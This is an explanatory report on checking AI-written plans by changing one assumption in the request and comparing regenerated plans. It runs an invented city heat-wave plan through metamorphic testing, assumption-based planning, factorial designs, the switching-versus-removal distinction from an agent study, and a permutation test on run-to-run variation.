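# Testing AI-Generated Plans by Changing Their Assumptions

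## What a changed-assumption test is and where it comes from

In a changed-assumption test, a reviewer checks an AI-written plan by changing one assumption in the request, having the system write the plan again, and seeing which parts differ. If the request now names schoolchildren instead of pensioners and the plan stays much the same, the audience probably had little influence on the plan. The method borrows from software testing, where engineers have used related checks since the late 1990s on programs whose answers are hard to verify.

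The *generator* is the AI system that writes the plan. Today it is usually a large language model, a program that learns from a lot of text to produce text. The *brief* is everything the generator receives: the goal, audience, facts, limits and instructions.

### The heat-wave brief

This report uses one invented example throughout. A city wants a plan for the next heat wave. In its brief, the city states that the plan is for older residents who live alone, the goal is fewer deaths, the budget is fixed, and the electricity stays on. The generator returns a long document with cooling centres in libraries, daily phone calls to people on a register, free transport and a leaflet.

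The reviewer now prepares several *altered briefs*, which are copies of the brief with one or more assumptions changed. Some contain a *target change*, which should change the plan, and others contain a *control change*, which should leave the substance of the plan as it was.

| Alteration | Kind | What the reviewer expects |
|---|---|---|
| The audience is outdoor workers | Target | Shade, water, rest breaks and earlier shifts replace phone calls to people at home; the budget limit holds |
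| The goal is relief of hospitals | Target | Priorities move towards the cases that fill beds; the audience stays the same |
| The power fails on day two | Target | Cooling centres and phone calls get a backup from day two; much of day one can stay |
| The city has another name | Control | Only the name differs, provided the brief itself supplies the local facts |
| The paragraphs come in another order | Control | Nothing of substance differs |

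The test then runs in six steps.

1. The reviewer keeps the original brief complete, including any standing instructions to the generator.
2. The reviewer writes down a prediction: which parts of the plan should change, in what direction, and which should stay.
3. The reviewer makes the altered brief.
4. The generator writes fresh plans from both briefs, in new sessions, with no earlier plan in view.
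5. The reviewer compares the two sets of plans with the prediction.
6. The reviewer reaches a verdict on that one assumption.

The prediction comes early because almost any difference between two plans can look sensible afterwards. Fresh sessions matter because if the reviewer shows the generator the old plan and asks for a revision, the test measures how well the generator edits rather than how well it uses an assumption. Step 4 calls for several plans from each brief because a language model can produce different plans from the same words, and this *run-to-run variation* would otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the alteration.

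### Why one plan read alone is not enough

Cooling centres, phone calls and leaflets all suit older people who live alone. They would also appear in nearly any heat-wave plan, so the generator could have produced them from the words "heat wave" alone. A generator's *default* is what it produces when the brief leaves an assumption unstated. When a default happens to fit the brief, it looks the same as a plan that follows from the brief. Repeating the phrase "older residents living alone" in every heading is little evidence that the plan depends on that assumption, because a generator can easily copy a phrase.

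The generator produces the plan *f(b)* from brief *b*. Saying that the audience shaped the plan means that *f(b′)*, the plan from the same brief with a different audience, would have been different. A reader who has only *f(b)* can still learn a good deal about its quality by reading carefully (whether the costs add up, whether the phone service has enough staff), but can't compare the two plans.

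If a reviewer has read part of a plan, is competent to judge it, and finds that its measures fit, it doesn't matter whether they came from the brief or from the generator's defaults. The origin matters in the rest of the plan, particularly where the city's situation is unusual. The default measures are wrong there, and they are hard to spot because they read like those in every other plan of its kind. A reviewer who can't read everything closely therefore has a reason to find out which assumptions the generator used.

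### The oracle problem

Software testers have long faced a version of this difficulty. A *test oracle* is a procedure that separates a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and the *oracle problem* is the difficulty of obtaining one. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to work by William Howden in 1978. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, starts with an easy case, a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, where the tester knows the right answers. For most real programs, the tester doesn't know the answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Barr and colleagues point out that when no automatic check will do, the last resort is a person with a sense of what the output should look like.

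The heat-wave plan is especially hard to check because no correct plan exists to compare it with, and two competent planners would write different ones. The death count after the summer comes too late, and it wouldn't show how many people another plan would have saved.

Testers have partial substitutes. An *assertion* is a condition that any acceptable output must meet. In the review's example, a year that the function reports as a leap year must be divisible by 4. For the city, the total cost must not exceed the budget. *Differential testing* runs two programs that should agree and treats disagreement as a possible fault. It works less well for plans, because two generators may produce different plans that are both reasonable. The third substitute compares related runs of the same program, and the changed-assumption test developed from it.

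### Metamorphic testing

In *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) objected that testers usually did nothing further with a test that the program passed. Chen and colleagues proposed assuming that the program still contained a fault and building new tests from the one it had passed.

One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The tester looks up 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, and the program correctly returns position 6. But the program wrongly skips an entry each time it moves to the upper part of the list. Looking up 18 and 40, the two neighbours of 25, exposes the bug. In the same way, a faulty procedure can produce a plan that looks sensible.

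In another of their examples, a program finds the shortest route between two points, *x* and *y*, in a network so large that nobody can practically check the result. If every link runs both ways, the distance from *y* to *x* must equal the distance from *x* to *y*. The tester can also pick any stop along the route and have the program measure the two parts, which must add up to the whole. A mismatch in either check reveals a fault, even though the tester never learns the true distance. Chen and colleagues add that the reversal check doesn't apply to a network with one-way links. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which relation should hold, and a reviewer needs the same kind of knowledge to predict what a power cut should do to a plan.

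Testers call such a rule a *metamorphic relation*. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, define it as a condition on two or more inputs and their outputs together,

*R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))*, with *n* ≥ 2,

that must hold if the program *f* is correct. The tester starts with source inputs, transforms them into follow-up inputs, runs the program on all of them and checks the relation. In a changed-assumption test the brief is the source input, the altered brief is the follow-up input, and the prediction does the work of the relation:

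- after a control change, *f(b′)* has the same substance as *f(b)*;
- after a target change, the parts of *f(b′)* that the reviewer named in advance differ from those of *f(b)* in the predicted direction, and the other parts keep their substance.

A language model produces a range of plans from the same brief, so both lines describe a pattern across several outputs rather than a single pair.

Satisfying a relation of this kind is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct. A route program that returned 7 for every pair of points would always pass the reversal check, and a generator that ignored its brief and always wrote the same heat-wave plan would pass every control change. The test therefore includes target changes as well. *Invariance*, the absence of substantive change after a control change, matters only if the generator also shows *responsiveness*, the degree to which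 its output changes after a target change.

### From programs to language models

Researchers began applying metamorphic testing to language processing fairly late. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) dates the first papers to 2018. Two years later, *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool. Its two main kinds of paired test correspond closely to control and target changes.

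In an *invariance test*, the tester makes a change that should not affect the result. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines and expected a system that rates the mood of a text to give the same rating. In a *directional expectation test*, the tester predicts which way the result should go. Ribeiro and colleagues added "You are lame." to the end of a tweet and expected the rating not to become more positive, with a small tolerance so that trivial changes didn't count as failures. Neither test requires hand-labelled tweets. Swapping place names changed the rating in 6 to 21 per cent of cases across the five systems they tested, all from 2019 or earlier. Those rates are now out of date, but the results of a user study may be more durable. Practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

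Unlike a mood rating, which is a single label, a plan has dozens of parts. The prediction that "the output should change" is therefore too crude for the heat-wave brief, because a plan that changed in every part after the power cut would satisfy it.

Later work applied the idea to large language models. *METAL* (2023) presented a framework that generates hundreds of metamorphic relations from templates. Zheng and colleagues, whose literature search ran to April 2026, found 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. Of these, 70 test the models and 34 use the models to help with testing; some do both. They describe the common procedure as transforming an input in a way that should preserve, or predictably change, some property of the output. Most of the transformations they review are meant to preserve the property, such as paraphrases, typing errors, synonyms and swapped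 demographic details. Target changes, which changed-assumption tests rely on most, have received less attention.

Some studies in the survey concern planning. One tests planners that act in a simulated environment. The testers alter positions, actions, conditions or scenes, and record a violation when the altered case yields a more efficient course of action than the original plan, which suggests that the original succeeded wastefully. Another study compares software agents by the state of the world they leave behind and ignores differences in wording. This principle is also sound for written plans, but it is harder to apply because a heat-wave plan, for example, has no effect on the world until somebody carries it out.

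Zheng and colleagues also point to two weaknesses in this literature. Most studies examine single prompts or isolated outputs, which is not a serious limitation for a reviewer with one brief and one document. The second weakness is more relevant to plan review. Many studies run each test only once or a few times, so an apparent violation may be ordinary run-to-run variation.

### Responsiveness and plan robustness

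The power cut can be used in two tests that are easy to confuse. A changed-assumption test evaluates the generator by telling it about the power cut and having it write a new plan. Alternatively, the reviewer can leave the existing plan unchanged and work out what would happen to it if the power failed. This measures *plan robustness*, the degree to which a fixed plan still works when an assumption turns out to be false.

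Percassi, Castellanos-Paez and colleagues, in *An Approach to Quantify Plans Robustness in Real-world Applications*, define robustness as a probability. For a plan π, a goal and a distribution of possible starting conditions *I*,

*R(π)* = the probability that π reaches the goal when the starting conditions come from *I*.

The toy case is a car that must come almost to rest about 100 units down a straight road. The plan is a fixed list of timed accelerations and decelerations, which stays the same while the drag and the strength of the acceleration vary. The tester tries the plan under many starting conditions and counts the successes. With *S* successes in *N* trials and no prior opinion, the estimate of robustness follows a Beta distribution with parameters *S* + 1 and *N* − *S* + 1. By that formula, twenty successes in twenty trials give 95 per cent confidence that the robustness is at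 least about 0.87.

A generator can respond to changed assumptions without writing robust plans, or the reverse. Given a brief in which the electricity stays on, a highly responsive generator may write a heat-wave plan that depends entirely on air-conditioned libraries and telephones. That plan follows the brief but fails on day two of a power cut. Another generator may include door-to-door visits and battery-powered fans in every heat-wave plan, whatever the brief contains. Its plan survives the power cut, but barely changes when the reviewer adds one to the brief. The reviewer therefore needs to check whether the original plan already covered the new case before counting a missing change as a failure.

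### One plan or many briefs

Developers and researchers usually want to know how a generator behaves in general, so they test it on many briefs. Metamorphic relations suit this well because a tester can define a relation once and apply it to any number of automatically generated inputs (Terragni, 2026, *From Untestable to Testable*). Terragni's group ran about 560,000 tests with 36 relations on three language models, all now old, and found an average failure rate of 18 per cent. The group then checked 937 of the apparent failures by hand and judged only about 62 per cent to be genuine. In some of the others, a paraphrase had changed the meaning, or two different outputs were both acceptable.

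A rate like that helps a city decide which generator to use, or how much to distrust it, but doesn't show whether the heat-wave plan under review is one of the failures. To find that out, the reviewer has to alter that plan's brief and write predictions for it by hand. The reviewer will probably manage only a few alterations, while a research group runs thousands.

A changed-assumption test generates new plans and compares them with one another, so it examines the original plan only indirectly. The results apply to the original only to the extent that the same process produced all the plans, with the same model, settings and complete brief. They are weaker evidence about the original if the supplier has since updated the model, or if somebody edited the plan by hand before it reached the reviewer.

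## Choosing the assumptions and writing the altered briefs

Somebody has to find an assumption before a reviewer can change it. The heat-wave brief states four: the audience, the goal, the budget and the electricity. The plan depends on many others, which probably nobody has checked because nobody stated them. Daily phone calls work only if the numbers on the register are current and people pick up. Cooling centres in libraries work only if the libraries have air conditioning and open at the weekend.

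### Finding the assumptions

Around 1990, when the end of the Cold War had left the US Army with outdated plans, the American research institute RAND developed a method for choosing which assumptions to test. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. Because that definition covers countless assumptions, including that the sun will rise tomorrow, the method treats an assumption as important if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan.

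The test can give odd results. In a draft concept for future land warfare, the RAND team and the officers who had written it agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Another assumption, from the same line of work, was that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. The Army had spent a lot of money and effort preparing for that, but its operations would stay the same if it had to fight a war alone, so the assumption fails the test. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective, which the concept never stated, passes because the concept is in serious trouble without it. Dewar and colleagues print nine sample assumptions, and in retrospect they thought only the implicit ones were arguably important.

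This is close to a definition of a target change in a changed-assumption test. The reviewer negates an assumption and asks whether a sensible planner would now write a different plan. If so, the assumption is worth an altered brief, and the reviewer can start predicting what should change. RAND's planners did all of this in their heads, but the reviewer can also run the generator and check whether its plan changes where a sensible planner's would.

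Dewar and colleagues also advise that statements expressing a choice are more useful for finding assumptions than statements expressing a quality. "We will stress offensive operations" is a choice, so a reader can ask what must be true for it to be the right one. A reader learns very little from "We will produce the highest quality soldiers", since no army would set out to produce bad ones. In the heat-wave plan, a promise of excellent care is no help, but the decision to make daily phone calls instead of home visits is useful. Omissions can also reveal assumptions. To show that the Army's concept assumed effective weapons, the RAND team would point to how much it relied on them and to the lack of any discussion of what to do if they failed. If the heat-wave plan contains nothing about unanswered calls, it rests on the assumption that people will answer.

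In his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar renames the important assumptions "load-bearing". In his example, someone planning a dinner date thinks about the table, the weather and the traffic, but never considers that the guest may be allergic to the seafood the restaurant serves. To find overlooked assumptions like this, Dewar recommends showing the list to somebody new and telling them that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. The newcomer then tends to add something that seems obvious, and some of the most critical assumptions turn up this way.

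After importance, RAND's method filters assumptions by *vulnerability*, which is whether a plausible event could break the assumption within the period the plan covers. A reviewer should use this filter with care, because it suits tests of a plan's robustness but matters less for responsiveness. For example, nobody expects the plan's audience to change from the city's older residents to outdoor workers by August, but swapping the audience is an excellent target change because so much of the plan should depend on it. A reviewer who tests only vulnerable assumptions would leave out this change.

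The list will still be too long. Dewar and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for what counts as a significant change until the list is manageable, and keeping items when in doubt. They also suggest that leaders, not just planners, help decide what to drop.

### Asking a model for the list

A reviewer can also ask a language model to list the assumptions. *GRASP* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan-writing system that includes this step. Early on, the system prompts a model to list the task's implicit constraints and the assumptions needed to interpret it. The system merges the answer into a running list and repeats the request until the list stops changing. Later, the model generates several strategies for the specific problem. For each strategy, the model receives the task, the problem and the strategy, and returns a numbered list of "constraints and implicit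 assumptions" before the system writes the plan.

The lists seem to help the planner. On a set of calendar-scheduling problems, GRASP with GPT-4o, now an old model, got 75.4 per cent right. When Srivastava and colleagues removed the early-stage lists of constraints and guidelines, accuracy fell to 58.5 per cent. But nobody used GRASP to test whether a plan depends on its assumptions. Higher accuracy doesn't show that a list is complete, or that its items are the ones that shaped the plan.

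The paper's examples give reason for caution. One list for a scheduling task has seven items, most of which repeat the task's own instructions about output format and working hours. One of the system's early plans for scheduling meetings contains a more useful example. One step requires the last day of departure to match the first day of arrival at the next event, but the task involves no travel. A careful reader can spot the assumption about trips because nothing in the task calls for that step.

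It is probably better to give the finished heat-wave plan to a model in a fresh session and ask what must be true for each measure to work. A model from another developer may be a better choice than the one that wrote the plan, which could overlook an assumption for the same reason it relied on it. The reviewer then applies RAND's test to every item. Models can list fifty assumptions in a few seconds, and most will be like the assumption that the sun will rise.

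### Writing down the predictions

Suppose the reviewer lists six assumptions, four stated in the brief and two unstated. The predictions might look like this.

| Assumption | Change | Parts that should move | Parts that should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audience is older residents who live alone | The audience is outdoor workers | Ways of reaching people; places to cool down; times of day | Total spending; the goal |
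| The goal is fewer deaths | The goal is relief of hospitals | Order of priorities; how the city measures success | Audience; total spending |
| The budget is fixed | The budget is fixed at half the amount | Number of centres; staff hours; the weakest measures go | Audience; the measures at the top of the list |
| The electricity stays on | The power fails on day two | Cooling and phone contact from day two; staff visit the addresses on the register | Most of day one; the health advice in the leaflet |
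| Libraries open at weekends (unstated) | Libraries close at weekends | Saturday and Sunday venues, and transport to them | Weekday centres; phone calls |
| The register is current (unstated) | The register is two years old | How the city finds people, for instance by a broadcast appeal to call in | Cooling centres; the leaflet's advice |

Reviewers are likely to skip the last column, "should stay", but it is needed to tell a generator that uses the new fact from one that writes a different plan every time. It also takes more thought to fill in. Outdoor workers might need help at lower temperatures than people at home, so a reviewer who put the plan's trigger temperature under "should stay" would record a failure where the generator had done well. When the reviewer can't tell whether a part should change, it is more honest to leave it out of both columns and not count it.

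A prediction should also be specific enough to be proved wrong. "The plan takes the power cut into account" is too vague, because it would be true of a plan that mentions the power cut in its introduction and is otherwise unchanged. "From day two, staff visit the addresses on the register" is better because a reader can check whether the plan includes it.

### How many briefs to write

If there are six assumptions with two possible values each, the smallest design changes one at a time and needs seven briefs, the original plus six altered ones. A *full factorial* design uses every combination, which takes 2⁶ = 64 briefs. In both designs, the reviewer needs several plans from each brief.

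| Design | Briefs | Plans at five runs each | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 7 | 35 | The effect of each assumption while the other five keep their original values |
| One at a time, plus every pair | 22 | 110 | Also how any two changes combine |
| Full factorial | 64 | 320 | Also how three or more changes combine |

What the cheapest design misses are *interactions*, cases in which the effect of one assumption depends on the value of another. Take the power cut and the old register. If only the power fails, staff can walk to the addresses on a good register. If only the register is old, the city can use television to ask people to call in. With both changes, neither works once the power is off, and the city has to send people to knock on every door in the hottest streets. Let *p* be the share of plans that include such door-knocking, with the first subscript for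 the power cut and the second for the old register. The interaction is

*I = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) − (p₁₀ − p₀₀)*,

that is, the effect of the power cut when the register is old, minus its effect when the register is current. A good generator would have *p₀₀ = p₁₀ = p₀₁ = 0* and *p₁₁ = 1*, so *I* = 1. A generator that never thought of door-knocking would have four zeros. The one-at-a-time design never produces the brief with both changes, so on this measure the two generators look identical.

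Interactions between assumptions can also hide one that matters. The original audience is older people who live alone, and either fact might be enough for the generator to include daily phone calls. If so, removing only "older" or only "who live alone" would leave the calls in the plan, and each fact would look irrelevant until the reviewer removed both.

Andrea Saltelli, who works on sensitivity analysis (the study of how a mathematical model's output depends on its inputs), has objected to one-at-a-time designs for years. Saltelli (2016) argues that in a model with ten inputs, such a design leaves 99.75 per cent of the possible combinations unexplored and can miss important inputs. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, his 2010 paper with Paola Annoni, describes the one-at-a-time approach as the most popular practice in the literature, even though statisticians have long known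 its shortcomings.

The 99.75 per cent comes from geometry. Scale each of *k* inputs to run from 0 to 1, so that all the possible combinations fill a cube with *k* dimensions. An analyst who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time moves only along the axes, and never leaves the ball that just fits inside the cube. The ball takes up

*π^(k/2) / (2^k · Γ(k/2 + 1))*

of the cube's volume, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For two inputs the share is 79 per cent, for three it is 52 per cent, and for ten it is 0.25 per cent. Nearly everything is in the corners, where several inputs are far from their central values at once.

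For yes-or-no assumptions, coverage can be measured by counting combinations rather than volume, and it also falls as assumptions are added. With six assumptions, seven briefs cover 11 per cent of the 64 combinations. With ten, 11 briefs would cover about 1 per cent of the 1,024 combinations.

How much this should worry a reviewer depends on the question. A modeller often doesn't know the true values of the inputs, and they may well lie in the corners. The city has one brief, and its reviewer wants to know how the assumptions in it affected one plan. The original brief is therefore a natural baseline, and changing one assumption at a time from there is a reasonable start. Saltelli's objection has more force when somebody generalises, for example by concluding from one altered brief that the generator takes account of audiences. It is also a reason to add a few combinations by hand, such as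 the power cut with the old register, where knowledge of the subject suggests that two changes together call for something new.

A full factorial design makes efficient use of its 320 plans because every plan helps test every assumption. Each assumption takes each of its two values in 32 of the 64 briefs, so even with one run per brief, the reviewer can compare 32 plans with 32 others. A *fractional factorial* design uses a carefully chosen subset of the briefs. Sixteen are enough to separate the effect of each assumption from all the two-way interactions, but some of those interactions can't be told apart from each other. Both designs need an outcome that can be counted across plans, such as whether the plan includes home visits. Both also produce some strange briefs, such as one that specifies whether a register of older residents is up to date when the plan is for outdoor workers and would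 make little use of it.

Some assumptions have more than two values. The budget could be any amount, and a heat wave can last two days or ten. *Latin hypercube sampling* spreads a small number of briefs evenly over such ranges. For *N* briefs, the tester cuts the range of each assumption into *N* slices, draws one value from each slice, and then shuffles the values so that each brief gets one per assumption. Four briefs for the city might be:

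- €150,000, seven days of heat, 8,000 people on the register;
- €250,000, three days, 4,000 people;
- €350,000, nine days, 2,000 people;
- €450,000, five days, 6,000 people.

These four briefs cover each quarter of every range exactly once, whereas a full grid with four values for each assumption would take 64 briefs. Saltelli recommends distributing the points as uniformly as possible over all the combinations, and this method comes close. For yes-or-no assumptions, it offers little more than a balanced random selection. Because any two of these briefs differ in three ways, the tester can't tell from a single pair what caused a difference, and has to fit a statistical model to many plans. That suits a developer who wants to know how a generator handles budgets in general better than a reviewer who has only an afternoon to check one plan.

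### Making the edit

An altered brief is useful only if it differs from the original in the assumption and as little else as possible. Testers call this a *matched edit*. Suppose the original brief contains the sentence "The electricity stays on." A reviewer makes a poor edit by deleting it and adding a paragraph at the end about a power failure on day two, with engineers who expect repairs to take a week and hospitals already on emergency generators. If the plan changes a lot, the changed assumption is only one of four possible reasons. The brief is also longer, with more words about electricity than about anything else. The new text is at the end, and the position of information in a long input can affect how much a language model uses it. The reviewer has also added two facts, about the repairs and the hospitals. Replacing the original sentence with "The electricity fails on day two",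 in the same place, avoids most of these problems.

Extra facts are the hardest to remove because the wording itself implies some of them. "Outdoor workers" implies people who are younger, have employers, and are away from home during the day. The reviewer can't change the audience to outdoor workers without also changing these facts, and a planner would want to use them anyway. The reviewer can treat them all as one change, but should then be careful with the conclusion. If early shifts replace phone calls in the plan, the generator used some part of that change, but the result doesn't show which part. Hidden facts are more damaging in control changes, where a new city name, for instance, may imply a different climate.

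The edit must also change every mention of the assumption. If the brief names outdoor workers at the top but still refers to "these elderly residents" further down, the generator has to resolve a contradiction, and the reviewer learns how it did so, not how the audience affects the plan. Even a consistent edit sometimes fails, because the generator treats an unusual brief as the familiar one it resembles, as language models have done with altered versions of well-known puzzles.

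If an assumption is unstated, the brief contains no words to replace. Simply adding "Libraries close at weekends" would also draw attention to libraries. A better method is to write two new briefs, one with "Libraries open at weekends" and one with "Libraries close at weekends", and compare the resulting plans. The original brief, which has neither sentence, serves as a third case that shows the default.

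Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, sort altered requests into those that change the situation, those that change the goals, and those that only reword the request. The first two kinds correspond to target changes and the third to a control change. A language model uses random numbers to choose each word or piece of a word from a set of probabilities. To study what would have happened in one particular case, Farzaneh and colleagues record these numbers and reuse them with the altered request, so that chance plays the same part in both outputs.

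They tried this with a small model that configures a simulated mobile network, and also estimated the random conditions in the network. Over 100 test cases, their predictions of what the data throughput would have been were off by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.28 for an independent rerun. For delay, the average errors were 0.35 and 0.52. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because they obtained the "true" answer by rerunning the network with the same random seed. The gain is uncertain for written plans. Most reviewers use a generator through a service that doesn't reveal its random numbers, and one extra word early in a long document would pair every later random number with a different word. The practical alternative is to do several fresh runs from each brief.

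### Switching an assumption or removing it

To check whether the audience affected the plan, a reviewer could replace "older residents who live alone" with "outdoor workers" or delete the audience from the brief. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) shows that these two edits can give very different results.

The study tested what an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools, does first after it is given a written plan. The tasks came from simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, and from AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications for travel, messaging, office work and banking. In each task, the agent could usefully look up two things, A and B, in either order. Plan A put A first and plan B put B first, and the plans differed only in that one stretch of text. In one hotel task, a single word changed from "ratings" to "prices". A third condition had no plan.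 The main experiment covered 160 tasks, with two wordings of each pair of plans and two models. Each combination had two runs with each plan and one without a plan, for a total of 3,200 runs.

Let *p(·)* be the probability that the agent looks up A, given what it received. Two effects follow.

- The *switching effect* is *D = p(plan A) − p(plan B)*.
- The *removal effect* is *R = p(plan A) − p(no plan)*.

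Now define *G = p(no plan) − p(plan B)*, the gap between the agent's default and its behaviour under the opposite plan. Adding *R* and *G* gives

*R + G = p(plan A) − p(no plan) + p(no plan) − p(plan B)*.

The two middle terms cancel, leaving *D*, so *D = R + G*. The removal effect is one part of the switching effect, and it can be small even when the other part is large.

That happened in the shop tasks with the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

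| Agent's choice | Plan A | No plan | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 90.89% | 84.90% | 0.26% |
| Target B | 1.04% | 2.60% | 94.01% |

In the remaining cases the agent did something else, such as looking up a third record. For target A, the switching effect is 90.89 − 0.26 = 90.63 percentage points, which means that the agent followed the plan almost every time. The removal effect is only 90.89 − 84.90 = 5.99 points, because the agent chose A in 84.90 per cent of runs without a plan, and no plan could have raised that by more than 15.10 points. Somebody who saw only the removal effect would wrongly conclude that the agent hardly used its plan. The difference between the two effects, *G*, is 84.90 − 0.26 = 84.64 points.

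The size of the removal effect depends on an arbitrary choice of which plan to remove. In the second row, measured with plan B and target B, the effect is 94.01 − 2.60 = 91.41 points. Removing plan A gives only 6 points for the same agent on the same tasks. Li and colleagues use the term *default trap* for mistaking a small removal effect for weak responsiveness. Across all six combinations of model and task type, the switching effect for A ranged from 67 to 99 points and the removal effect from 6 to 24.

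A second experiment changed the default itself. Li and colleagues took 40 shop and airline tasks in which A was the first record on the customer's account and B the last, then reversed the order of the list and changed nothing else. They tested three models, with 2,160 runs in total. Without a plan, the models chose A between 63.3 and 98.3 points less often when it was at the end of the list. In the shop tasks, Luna's rate of choosing A fell from 96.7 per cent to zero. Its removal effect for A rose from 3.3 points to 100, and its removal effect for B fell from 100 to zero. The switching effect for A did not change with the order. It was 100 points for five of the six combinations of model and task type, and 96.7 for the sixth.

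So the removal effect depended heavily on the order of a list of records unrelated to the plan. Depending on that order, an experimenter who used only removal could have reported either that Luna ignores plan A or that it follows plan A completely.

Removing a plan removes its priority, but it also shortens the text and takes away any general guidance the plan contained. To see how much that matters, Li and colleagues ran a further 3,240 trials on parts of plans. In the airline tasks, one of the smaller models chose A 26.7 points more often with guidance that expressed no preference than with no plan. A single sentence stating the priority, without the rest of the plan, still produced switching effects for A of 86.7 to 100 points in the shop and airline tasks. A large switching effect therefore shows that the agent responded to the changed sentence, but not that the rest of the plan had any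 effect.

A large switching effect does not show that the agent did its job better. In 1,080 runs that continued to the end of the task, Luna's switching effect in the shop tasks was 93.3 points, but Luna completed 80.0 per cent of those tasks without a plan, 77.8 per cent with plan A and 75.6 per cent with plan B. For all the shop and airline groups, the differences from having no plan were too uncertain to tell whether the plans helped or harmed.

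There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. Li and colleagues selected tasks with two clear options and measured only a single first step. Luna helped to write the plans for the main experiment, in which it was also one of the agents. Matched edits took work even at this scale. Review led to changes in 53 of the 72 AgentDojo pairs, and the others still had contradictions and leftover wording to fix in the final round. The averages also hide failures. In the hotel task with the one-word change, Luna asked for prices in all five runs with the first wording, including the two with instructions to start with ratings, so the switching effect for that wording was zero.

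The larger reservation is that the study measures how agents follow plans they are given, whereas a changed-assumption test measures how a generator follows a brief when it writes the plan. There is no reason to expect the same percentages, and applying the lesson to generators is an inference. The equation *D = R + G* still applies, because it is arithmetic and holds for any countable outcome. Generators seem likely to have defaults strong enough to make *G* large for something as standard as a heat-wave plan, but this needs to be tested.

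Suppose nine in ten plans include daily phone calls with the original brief, eight in ten with the audience deleted, and none with the audience changed to outdoor workers. The second rate is high because the generator's default heat-wave plan is already a plan for older people. Then *R* is 0.1, *G* is 0.8 and *D* is 0.9. A reviewer who only deleted the audience would wrongly report that the generator had ignored it.

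Reviewers should test an assumption mainly by switching its value. The new value should call for something the generator wouldn't write by default, since otherwise a generator that ignores the brief could pass by luck. Deleting the assumption is still useful because it shows the reviewer what the default is. With six assumptions, adding a deletion for each increases the one-at-a-time design from seven briefs to 13, or 65 plans at five runs each. If that is too many, the reviewer can hold off on deletions until a switch produces a surprising result.

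## Telling a real change from run-to-run variation

Suppose the reviewer has one heat-wave plan from the original brief and one from the brief with the power cut, and only the second includes home visits. The power cut may be the reason, or the generator may include home visits in about half of its heat-wave plans whatever the brief contains. In that case, two plans from the same brief would differ on home visits half the time, and a quarter of all pairs would show the pattern the reviewer saw, with visits only in the second plan.

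Long plans make this worse. If the generator includes each of twenty optional measures nine times in ten, two plans from the same brief differ on 3.6 measures on average (20 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A reviewer who searches those differences will probably find one that seems to fit the power cut. A reviewer who compares only one pair can also miss a real effect. If the power cut raises the share of plans with home visits from five in ten to nine in ten, half of all pairs still show no difference on that measure.

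The variation comes mainly from the random numbers a language model uses to choose its words. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable option. Some variation remains even at zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-mini, an older model, produced distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of exact repeats at temperature zero and in almost all of them at 0.7.

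*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the variation that remains at temperature zero to how busy the server is. The server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum. When two words are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the document may then differ too.

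Many reviewers can't set the temperature to zero. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in several languages, notes that some reasoning models don't accept the setting, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let users choose a temperature.

Much of this variation is harmless. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that variation matters only when runs differ in properties relevant to the process. Two leaflets that give the same advice in different words do not differ in this way. The reviewer therefore needs to choose a relevant property and measure it in several plans from each brief.

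### A permutation test on eight plans

The reviewer predicted that the power cut would lead to more measures that work without electricity. To test this, the reviewer generates four plans from each brief and counts the steps that need no electricity. These are the (invented) results:

- With the power on, the plans have 1, 2, 1 and 2 such steps, a mean of 1.5.
- With the power cut, they have 5, 4, 6 and 5, a mean of 5.

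The means differ by 3.5 steps. A *permutation test* measures how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. If the power cut made no difference, all eight plans came from the same source, and the labels "power on" and "power cut" are arbitrary. The reviewer could write the eight numbers on cards, shuffle them and deal four into a power-on pile and four into a power-cut pile. There are 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70 ways to split the cards, all equally likely. Only the actual split puts 4, 5, 5 and 6 in the power-cut pile and gives a difference of 3.5. The next-largest difference is 2.5.

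The *p-value* is the share of splits with a result at least as extreme as the real one, which here is 1/70, or about 0.014. If the power cut had no effect, a result this extreme would occur in about one in 70 tests. Researchers call a result *significant* when the p-value is below a threshold, usually 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the generator ignored the power cut, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect, which is 3.5 steps.

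Another split, with all the large numbers in the power-on pile, gives a difference of −3.5. The reviewer can leave this split out only because the direction of the difference was predicted in advance. Otherwise, both splits count and the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

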